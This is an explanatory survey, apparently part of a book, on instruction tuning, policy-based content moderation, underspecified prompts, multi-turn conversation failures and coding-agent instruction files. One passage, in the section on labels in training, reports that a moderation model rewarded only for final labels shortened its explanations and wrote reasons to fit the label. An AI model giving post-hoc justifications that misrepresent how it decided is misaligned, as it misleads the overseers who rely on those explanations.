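If tuning mainly selects among things a model can already do, it should leave most of the model's internal mechanisms unchanged. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models a false statement that contradicts what they learned in pre-training, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", followed by the start of the same sentence. A few attention heads largely determine whether the model repeats "basketball" or gives the true answer. The researchers asked whether instruction tuning changes which heads determine the answer (rewiring) or only how much influence the same heads have (gating).

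They compared base and tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In each pair, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same. The connections between heads had changed more. Of those in either version's top 50, 61% were in both for Llama, 54% for Gemma and 39% for Qwen. Disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt made base models follow the false statement 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while disabling random nearby heads had almost no effect.

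Tuning changed the models' behaviour a lot, even without rewiring them. The base models followed the false statement in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned ones in 22% to 37%. But when a longer passage supported the falsehood with invented details, the tuned models followed it at least 88% of the time. These results cover small models and one-word answers. The prompts also lacked the markers that normally surround a user's message, and other studies suggest that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at those markers.

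Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what models represent internally with what they answer. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions to detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes were accurate, but the models' own answers were not, and tuning made those answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether statements containing "not" were true, tuning corrected the answers of several base models whose internal states already held the right information. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled texts to the fine-tuning data improved the authorship answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages.

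Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the hypothesis, at least for how the model represents the text. But in the two models whose training he could follow stage by stage, the change in the authorship answers came from the early layers, so it wasn't a superficial change of style at the end of the network.

There is therefore good evidence for the claim about form, since a base model can adopt the style of an assistant with about a thousand examples or a good prompt. The claim about ability is only partly right. Tuning often draws on information already in the network, but a model that contains the information may still answer wrongly, and in mathematics accuracy keeps improving with thousands more examples.

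## Content moderation from a written policy instead of labelled posts

Content moderation means deciding which posts break a platform's rules. A platform usually has both a written policy and a record of past decisions on individual posts, so moderation allows a direct comparison of written descriptions and labels. Some policies are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and about 26,000 in Meta's.

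### Classifiers and policy readers

A conventional moderation classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a safety policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers the policy from what the unsafe posts have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an alternative to classifiers trained on labelled posts. The language model takes a policy and a post, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. Anyone can download it. According to OpenAI, the larger of its two versions has 117 billion weights, 5.1 billion of them active at a time, and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor.

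Like the prompted model in the refund example, a policy reader estimates the probability of a label from a text q that includes the rule. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, write q as three pieces of text joined together:

q = Instruction + Policy + Content

The instruction sets the task and the form of the answer, the policy defines a violation, and the content is the post to be judged. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends dividing the policy into definitions, violations and safe content, followed by four to six short borderline examples. It also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and to state which rule applies if two conflict. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, though the model can handle about 10,000. Meta's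 policy would have to be split up or shortened, and OpenAI found that putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

### One changed line in a game forum's policy

One of OpenAI's suggested uses is a video game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Suppose the forum's policy has three lines:

- Violates: giving others the means to cheat, such as a download link or working instructions.
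- Safe: discussing, reporting or complaining about cheating.
- Safe: sharing cheat codes for story mode, which has only one player.

The game's developer then adds a public leaderboard for story mode, and the moderators change the last line to "Violates: sharing cheat codes for story mode."

| Post | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This aimbot still works in ranked matches, link below | violates | violates |
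| Type this code in story mode for unlimited ammunition | safe | violates |
| I think the player in first place is cheating | safe | safe |
| The story-mode code from the last game still works | safe | unclear |

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the new line in the policy applies to the next post the model reads. A classifier trained under the old policy learned from many examples that the words "story mode" make a violation less likely. In a simple model like the refund classifier, those words would have a negative weight. The classifier will keep passing these posts until someone finds the old examples in the training data, relabels them and retrains the classifier.

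The last post doesn't contain the code, but anyone who remembers the code can learn from the post that the code works. The policy reader will still give a verdict, but its written reasoning may show the moderators that the line has a gap, a problem the next section examines.

### The decision threshold

Like the refund classifier, a moderation system has a threshold, τ, and it flags a post if P(violation | q) ≥ τ. Developers choose τ by weighing precision, the share of flagged posts that really are violations, against recall, the share of violations that the system flags. Suppose the forum tries two thresholds on 1,000 labelled posts, 50 of them violations (made-up numbers):

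| Threshold | Posts flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 30 | 91% | 60% |

A forum that deletes flagged posts automatically might set the threshold for flagging at 0.9, while one that sends them to a moderator might set it at 0.5. Both need labelled posts to choose the threshold, even if the model is given the written policy.

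Reasoning makes the threshold less useful. By the time the model writes its label, it has usually stated its conclusion, so the probability of the label is close to 0 or 1 and moving τ changes little. Liu and colleagues tried generating several lines of reasoning r for the same post and averaging the results:

P(violation | q) = Σ P(violation | r, q) × P(r | q)

If four out of five lines of reasoning end with a probability of 0.99 and the fifth with 0.02, the average is 0.80, which reflects the model's uncertainty better than any single answer. On one of Meta's tasks, averaging raised recall at 90% precision by about five percentage points, with no further gain beyond four samples. On another task, Meta had the model give a first decision, answer some narrower questions and then decide again, which raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%.

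### OpenAI's results and the cost of reasoning

In its main internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The gpt-oss-safeguard models beat both the gpt-oss models they were built from and the much larger gpt-5-thinking. They also did slightly better than every other model tested on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, but slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking on ToxicChat, a public set of queries to a chatbot.

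OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy, and may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It also says the model is slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, on its own products, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing.

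For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore combines the two methods. A small, fast classifier picks out posts on the subject, and Safety Reasoner checks only those. As a made-up example, suppose the forum gets 100,000 posts a day and its classifier passes on 2,000. If these include 98% of the violations and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, the system catches about 88% of all violations. The reasoning model can't catch violations that the classifier drops, so the classifier's threshold has to be low enough to let some irrelevant posts through.

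This arrangement also keeps labels useful for longer. The forum's classifier only has to recognise that a post is about cheating, and the new line on story mode doesn't change that. The moderators would need new labels only if they made a rule about another subject.

A model can combine features of both methods. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a model with 0.3 billion weights that receives descriptions of the task and labels along with the text, but classifies everything in one pass without generating text. It scored about as well as moderation models with 7 to 27 billion weights on nine benchmarks, and processed up to 16 times as much text in the same time.

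### How many labels a trained classifier needs

Le Scao and Rush measured a prompt's value by how many extra labelled examples a classifier needed to match it. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) applies the same idea to recent models, and cites several studies in which small fine-tuned models beat larger prompted ones once they had enough labels.

The number of labelled examples a trained model needs to match or beat a prompted one varies widely. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites Pecher and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted models, but sometimes thousands to beat them on tasks with only two labels. It also cites Zschache and Hartwig (2026), whose logistic regression, trained on 189 examples, was more accurate than every model they prompted without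 examples and used a small fraction of the energy.

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compares trained classifiers with a prompted model designed for such decisions. The best trained classifier needed about 9 labels per class to match the prompted model on 20 banking intents, about 95 on tweets and about 500 on financial complaints. With 5 labels per class on tweets and complaints, using the labelled examples in the prompt gave 74.1% accuracy, while training a classifier on them gave 57.4%. Combining that classifier with the prompted model's answers gave 75.7%.

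In *Large Language Models For Text Classification* (2025), two simple older methods outperformed most language models on a two-label task, so having only two labels doesn't by itself make a task hard for a trained classifier. The difficulty probably depends more on how clearly the wording of a text indicates its label. A request for a new bank card usually mentions a card, while a post can break a rule on harassment without using any particular word. Moderation therefore probably needs many labelled examples, which fits OpenAI's figure of tens of thousands.

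Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and compared models given the written policy in the prompt with models given definitions of the labels and ten typical moderated posts for each. The table gives results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5, written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
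| Gemini 3.5, past decisions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, past decisions | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only about 27 of these posts (2.7%) were violations, so catching one more raises recall by almost four points. The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful, but the gap to Bluesky's system is too large to be due to chance. Bluesky's system flagged no harmless posts, while nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were harmless.

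The examples took much more computation than the text, because they included images that the model had to process again for every post. Gemma 4 ran more than six times slower with the examples. Models flagged about twice as many posts when given only short definitions of the labels as when they also had the policy's specific rules and exceptions.

### A changed policy and the model's own idea of harm

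A model can do well with a written policy without using it, if the policy matches what the model would label harmful anyway. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they were about as accurate without the standard definition of safety as with it. T0++ could similarly answer inference questions whatever instruction the prompt contained.

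The researchers then changed the definitions of safe and unsafe. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral information about a sensitive subject unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the new definitions, but the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to choose between "class 1" and "class 2" under the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many. This shows that they understood the definitions well enough to have applied them more often when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe".

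Most judges had no trouble applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. A forum's rule on cheat codes is probably closer to this policy, since it conflicts with little that a model has learned about harm. However, under the ball-sports policy, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the texts that were harmful in the usual sense but unrelated to sport.

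Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested images under policies for different settings, such as medical education and a family website. They paired cases in which the same image was acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right:

| Model | F1 | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2% |
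| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner's scores show that F1 can be misleading. If half the cases are violations, a model that blocks every image gets an F1 of 0.67 but no pairs right. GuardReasoner and Llama Guard, both specialised moderation models, nearly always failed to change their verdicts correctly when the policy changed. Majumdar and colleagues found a similar result on Bluesky posts. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.24, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

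Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on such pairs. Part of the loss is:

max(0, m − [s(block | forbidding policy) − s(block | permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for blocking the image and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero only if the score is at least m higher under the policy that forbids the image than under the other policy. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both and incurs the full loss m. Removing this term lowered F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. Half of the test used the family of policies the model had trained on, but the model also got 70.4% of pairs right under new policies, compared with 55.9% for Gemini.

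Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, applied a similar idea to text. They trained a model with 9 billion weights on the same posts under many contradictory policies, from very permissive to very strict, so that no single idea of harm could produce the right answers. The model had an F1 of 91% on their own hate speech test, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 87%. Both scored 84% on an outside benchmark, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers had built their own test with the same methods as the training data.

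A model that moderates from a written policy should change its verdicts when the policy's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four judges responded strongly and in the right direction when a policy became stricter or more lenient. They also changed some verdicts when the policy was only reworded, and the judge least affected by rewording one policy was the most affected by rewording another. A forum would therefore benefit from rerunning its tests even after only rewording its policy.

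### Updating decisions through precedents

Moderators can also change a system's decisions by changing the cases it compares new posts with. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe such a system, CaseLaw, developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model first turns a post into a short structured description that keeps suspicious phrases word for word. Another model converts the description into a list of numbers, and the system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of labelled posts. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The system applies the label with the most votes, or passes the post to a person if no case qualifies.

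If someone posted a new story-mode code in the game forum, the system would retrieve earlier posts with such codes, all labelled safe. Once the moderators relabelled those posts as violations, the system would classify the next such post as a violation, without retraining or a rewritten prompt.

The researchers collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 5,000 of them for testing, and 20 expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. A change of policy then gave 10,000 of the posts new labels. The table shows precision and recall averaged over the four levels:

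| Method | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt with the policy, no examples | 49.8% and 49.8% | 45.9% and 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% and 76.6% | 65.1% and 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% and 83.9% | 82.9% and 82.8% |

The prompted model lost only about four points, but it had been poor from the start. Subtle levels of risk seem hard to convey through a policy alone, at least to the mid-sized model tested here. CaseLaw had an advantage after the change partly because its library contained the new labels, whereas the fine-tuned model apparently had not been retrained on them. With CaseLaw, the forum would not have to retrain a model, but it would still have to find and relabel its old story-mode posts.

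Precedents can also mislead a model. When Majumdar and colleagues gave prompted models the moderated posts most similar to the one under review, instead of typical ones, the models flagged too many posts. Nearly all the examples were violations, and the only safe ones were ten posts from organisations such as news media, so the closest matches to a harmless post on a sensitive subject were all violations. CaseLaw's library includes safe posts, and Lu and colleagues recommend balancing the number of cases across labels.

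### Labels in training and testing

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts under a given policy. A policy reader thus also learns from labels, though they teach it how to apply a policy rather than where one policy draws the line. (OpenAI also trains its chat models on its own safety rules, so that they follow them without a separate moderator.)

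This kind of training can need far fewer labels than ordinary fine-tuning. In Meta's experiments, reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched fine-tuning on tens of thousands. On one task, training on 61 examples that the untrained model had answered inconsistently worked as well as training on all 677. This matters because good labels are slow to produce. In the process Liu and colleagues describe, policy makers label a few hundred posts themselves, then spend about two months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week and often have to correct them.

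When the researchers rewarded only the final label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly wrote reasons to fit the label instead of working from the post. The researchers countered this by also rewarding the length and quality of the reasoning. Moderators who use a model's explanation to find gaps in a policy therefore can't assume that it shows how the model reached its verdict.

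Models can now produce much of the training data themselves. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, trained a system to detect misleading advertisements using about 120,000 examples labelled mostly by a larger model. A version whose only examples of violations were summaries of real advertisements that a model had altered came within 0.2% of the full version's F1 on violations. They still had specialists correct the labels in the test set of about 2,000 advertisements.

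Even careful labelling can't settle every case. Majumdar and colleagues collected posts on which two models had applied Bluesky's policy differently, and two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better. Their agreement was 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For posts like these, a test set mostly measures whether a model interprets the policy as the annotators did.

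## A travel assistant's prompt and the requirements it leaves out

A moderation policy has to sort posts into a few categories, but a prompt for a travel assistant has to work for every trip that users might ask about. Travel advice can also go wrong in many more ways than a label can, and no developer foresees them all. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle the requirements that a prompt leaves out. They define underspecification as omitting essential requirements from a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible.

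### The prompt and its gaps

Their main example is a published prompt for a travel adviser, which consists of a sentence on the model's role and seven short instructions. The researchers drew up a list of 20 requirements for such an adviser, nine of them taken from the prompt itself. Some of each kind are:

| In the prompt | Not in the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Consider budget, dates and interests | Mention visa and entry rules |
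| Ask for details such as dietary restrictions | Warn about weather that could affect activities |
| Don't handle bookings | Point out that some transport is seasonal |
| Be friendly, casual and enthusiastic | Suggest public transport |
| Be culturally sensitive | Mention local regulations or park rules |
| Clarify ambiguous preferences | Suit activities to the travellers' ages, if given |

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to plan a seven-day trip to China in July and gets an itinerary covering Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai. The answer follows the prompt even if it doesn't mention visas or summer storms.

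Developers mostly find such gaps by trial and error. They write a prompt, read some answers, notice a fault and add a sentence. Yang and colleagues calculated how many answers a developer has to read to discover a missing requirement with probability p:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − relevant × violated × noticed)

The number of answers a developer must read to find a violated requirement depends on three factors: the share of requests to which the requirement applies, the share of those where the model violates it, and the chance that the developer notices a violation. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it half the time, and the developer notices every violation. The developer would need to read 29 answers to be 95% sure of finding the problem. A missing weather warning is harder to notice than a rude answer. Suppose the warning matters for only 10% of requests,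 the model still omits it half the time, and the developer notices half of the omissions. The number then rises to 119, and the developer would have to read another 119 answers after every change to the prompt or the model.

### Sixty requirements for three tasks

Yang and colleagues used three tasks to measure what models do without being told: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They collected 200 requests for each task and set aside half for testing. Their 60 requirements, 20 per task, came from developers' published prompts (35%), a language model asked to think of possible failures (23%), and a language model's analysis of mistakes in other models' answers (42%). The researchers kept a requirement from the last two groups if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. That is a weak standard for calling a requirement essential.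 One of the 20 travel requirements is a section on safety for people travelling alone, which most families wouldn't need.

Each test prompt contained a one-line description of the task and 10 of its 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short Python program or an LLM judge then checked every answer against all 20. A person reviewed 1,095 of the judges' verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

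Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it. The three models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, which guessed the most at 44.7%. How often the models guessed depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

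| Requirements | Guessed when unstated |
| --- | --- |
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applying to every request | 53.2% |
| Applying only under some condition | 22.9% |
| From developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| From a model's list of possible failures | 40.0% |
| From mistakes in models' answers | 21.5% |

The format figure comes from only five requirements. The requirements behind the last figure were listed because other models had failed to meet them, which partly explains why that figure is low.

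Conditional requirements, such as the warning about weather, are the hardest to guess because they concern unusual cases. Yang and colleagues think training after pre-training has already taught models the most widely shared requirements, such as starting with a summary. A summary suits almost any answer, so thousands of training examples reinforce the habit. A visa reminder helps only when someone is crossing a border, so the model has to recognise that situation as well as know the rule.

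The scores make models look better at conditional requirements than they are, because the judges counted a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply. Suppose 20 of 100 requests involve a foreign trip and the model mentions visas in 10 of those 20. It scores 90%, although it reminded only half of the travellers who needed it.

Only 14% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts were conditional. The models would have met most of the requirements without being told to, and the prompts mostly left out the rarer cases that models tend to miss.

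### When the model changes

A developer might leave out requirements the model already meets. This is risky because the model's guess about an unstated requirement depends on the rest of the prompt and on the model version. Across prompts, scores for unstated requirements had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated ones. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from ones that conflicted with each other. With those excluded, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and between 7 and 8 for unstated ones.

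Yang and colleagues then compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left a requirement's score unchanged or improved it, but 22.9% made it worse. In an update, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points, almost twice the share of stated ones. Updating GPT-4o from the May to the August 2024 version, for example, made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim. The prompts had stayed the same, so developers who had tested their product in June would have had no reason to test it again.

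A developer who tests only the requirements stated in the prompt will miss the ones most likely to get worse. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full list of requirements outside the prompt, testing all of them whenever the model changes, and then deciding again which ones to state in the prompt.

These models are all old now, and newer ones probably guess more of the unstated requirements. But the pattern recurred in two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones. The paper also reports similar results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later reasoning model.

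### Choosing what to state

Stating every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models meet requirements less reliably when there are many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. The drop was much larger for some requirements, such as using analogies and examples to explain code, where GPT-4o's rate fell by 81 percentage points. A few requirements are in tension, such as writing for beginners and describing how the code handles errors, but this doesn't explain many of the losses. The next section looks at why long lists of instructions fail.

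If stating too little and stating too much both cause failures, a developer has to choose. With 19 requirements there are 2^19 possible selections, or 524,288, too many to try by hand. Yang and colleagues had a program search for a good one. This is a form of automatic prompt optimisation, in which software tries out different prompts and keeps the one that scores best. For the travel adviser, the search works as follows:

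1. The program treats each requirement as a switch, on if the prompt states it and off if it doesn't, and builds a prompt from one setting of the switches.
2. The model answers 30 training requests with this prompt.
3. The Python programs and LLM judges check each answer against all 20 requirements, including the unstated ones. The share of the 600 checks that the answers pass is the prompt's score.
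4. After several prompts, the program divides the settings it has tried into a better and a worse group. It then looks for a new setting that resembles the better group and differs from the worse one.
5. It repeats this until it has tried nine prompts, and keeps the one with the highest score.

Step 4 uses a standard method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It estimates how probable a setting is in the better group and in the worse group, and favours settings with a high ratio of the first probability to the second. Suppose the visa requirement was on in both of the best prompts but in only one of the four worst. Ignoring the method's smoothing, "on" has a probability of 1 in the better group and 0.25 in the worse one, a ratio of 4, so the next prompt will probably include the visa requirement. If the instruction to show enthusiasm was off in both of the best prompts and on in three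 of the worst, the same calculation favours leaving it out.

The researchers compared this with three other methods, starting from prompts that stated 19 requirements for Llama 3.3. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites a prompt once without testing it. Another program, COPRO, has a language model propose new wordings and keeps those that score well. One version of it used a general LLM judge and the other used the checks for individual requirements. The first three columns give the percentage of requirements met:

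| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Tokens in travel prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 75.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 299 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 1,233 |
| COPRO, general judge | 80.4 | 78.5 | 86.8 | 234 |
| COPRO, checks for each requirement | 84.2 | 81.1 | 91.3 | 281 |
| Choosing what to state | 77.3 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 170 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.8 points is the average for the last two methods. Choosing which requirements to state gained 3.8 points by itself and made the travel prompt 43% shorter. But neither method gained a full point on travel advice, so the main benefit there was the shorter prompt. Part of the advantage of the detailed checks comes from spending more. On the code-explanation task, COPRO with the general judge came within 0.2 points of the version with detailed checks when both had the same budget,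 about $5 per prompt.

The program needs scored examples, so this method still depends on human judgement. Unlike a labelled dataset, the 30 requests don't need reference answers, but somebody has to decide what the requirements are and confirm that the checks work. The score also weights all requirements equally, so an answer that lacks enthusiasm loses as much as one that omits a visa rule. The 30 requests may also miss rare cases: a requirement that applies to 5% of requests has a 21% chance of applying to none of the 30, and then the scores provide no evidence that stating it helps.

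### The same requirement in other words

COPRO's better version mostly kept the prompts' content and changed its presentation. In one example, it reorganized 19 loose points about explaining code into 14 numbered ones, with headings and a more logical order, and raised the score from 75.4% to 86.7%. So the wording and layout of a requirement can matter, as well as whether the prompt includes it.

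Layout alone once had large effects. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing details such as spacing, separators and capital letters in few-shot prompts could shift a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Some of the sensitivity researchers have reported may come from rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong when they take an unexpected form.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, avoided much of that problem by testing a requirement that leaves little room for interpretation. They asked 13 models 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, phrasing the requirement in several ways. A program counted the words in everything the model wrote. The table gives the results for 11 models, without two Gemini models whose saved answers almost never passed:

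| Instruction | Correct length |
| --- | --- |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

In a second round, "Use no word count except N" brought the figure down to 18.7%. Negative wording did not always hurt, since the clumsy double negative at the top did as well as the plain request. Positive wordings could also do badly. In a test of nine models, the plain instruction succeeded 54.9% of the time, while "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which is longer and puts the number at the end, succeeded 36.7% of the time.

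People don't seem to have this difficulty. Five annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" means exactly N words, yet the models scored 12 points lower with that wording than with the plain instruction.

The effect also differed between requirements. When the models had to use a given word exactly once, a positive instruction worked 77% of the time and one phrased with "avoid" worked 44% of the time. When they had to return data in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read, the "avoid" version did better, succeeding in 20.6% of cases compared with 13.1% for the positive one. A developer therefore has to test the wording for each requirement and can't rely on a rule such as "always phrase instructions positively".

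Wording can also change which model seems best. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N". Among pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24% swapped places. The tests ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and allowed only short outputs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the best current models can count words when they have time to check.

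### Requests that arrive in pieces

Users leave things out too. The person planning a week in China may mention only in a third message that a child is coming along, and in a fifth that the budget is small. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether it matters when the information arrives. They took 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including programming, school maths and summarising, and split each into pieces. One maths problem becomes five messages:

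1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth message will give three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when the melting comes up in a later message.

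A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so the model often had several attempts. Even so, all 15 models did worse on every task than when they got the whole instruction at once, by 39% on average. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the text was not itself the problem.

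Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to measure aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. They concluded that the models could still do the tasks, but much less consistently. The measures are somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because four of the six tasks have only right and wrong answers. A model that solves such a problem in only two runs out of ten still gets full marks for aptitude.

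The transcripts suggested several causes. The models attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on their earlier attempts when new information contradicted them. The first and last messages influenced their answers more than those in between. Long answers made the problem worse by adding assumptions, which may be why the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into only two messages was enough to cause the problem.

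Repeating the information recovers only part of the lost performance. GPT-4o averaged 59% on four of the tasks when the pieces came one by one, 65% when every message repeated the earlier ones, and 77% when a final message restated everything. It scored 93% when it received the complete instruction at once. Even after a final restatement, the mistaken attempts remain in the text the model reads. This is a reason to start a new conversation, as Laban's team recommends, ideally with a summary of all the requests so far.

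Newer models have improved a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the tests in early 2026 and found an average drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Losses may be larger with real users, because they also change their minds, which the simulated user never did.

The size of the drop depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split up 750 questions that each require several facts, and tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores fell by 17% when the models answered from memory. When a program first searched a collection of documents for each message, scores fell by 12% if the search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16% if it used only the latest message. A search that uses only the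 latest message may miss the right document, because a message like "it was that person's second film" is a poor search query.

This suggests that the drop comes from how the model handles a conversation rather than from a lack of ability, since the same model does well when it gets the same information in one message. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) similarly attributes the drop to a failure to work out what the user means, and proposes using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction.

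Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) showed in *Found in Conversation* that training can also change this habit. They first trained five small models on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for what is missing. They then used two copies of each model. One copy read a whole maths problem in a single message, the other received it in pieces, and training moved the second copy's probabilities for the final answer towards those of the first. Afterwards, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores on maths problems that arrived in pieces. The study used school maths problems and models with at most 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how far the result applies to planning a holiday. A later section covers how often models fail to ask when something is unclear.

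### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents, models that read, edit and run code by themselves, write their requirements in a project file so they don't have to repeat them in every conversation. The file is usually named AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's Claude Code, CLAUDE.md, and the agent's software adds it to the prompt. More than 60,000 public projects have one, which makes these files a rare public record of how developers specify behaviour in text.

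For *Agent READMEs* (2025), Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues collected 2,303 such files. The typical length was 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and 336 for OpenAI's Codex. The researchers sorted the contents of 332 files by hand. Most covered testing (76%), coding style and other implementation details (71%), the structure of the software (68%) and how to build and run it (63%). Only 15% mentioned security, and about as many mentioned speed. Like the travel prompt, the files tend to include everyday requirements but omit many that matter when something goes wrong. Agents may still write secure code without being told to, but the study didn't test this.

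The files also show how prompts grow. Developers had changed about 60% to 67% of the files at least once after creating them, often a day or so after the previous change. In a sample of 100 changes, the researchers counted 78 additions of instructions and 19 deletions. One developer added a rule to write tests for every change and run them before saving the work to the project's history. This is the trial and error that Yang and colleagues describe, and it makes the lists of requirements longer because few developers go back to check which ones are still necessary.

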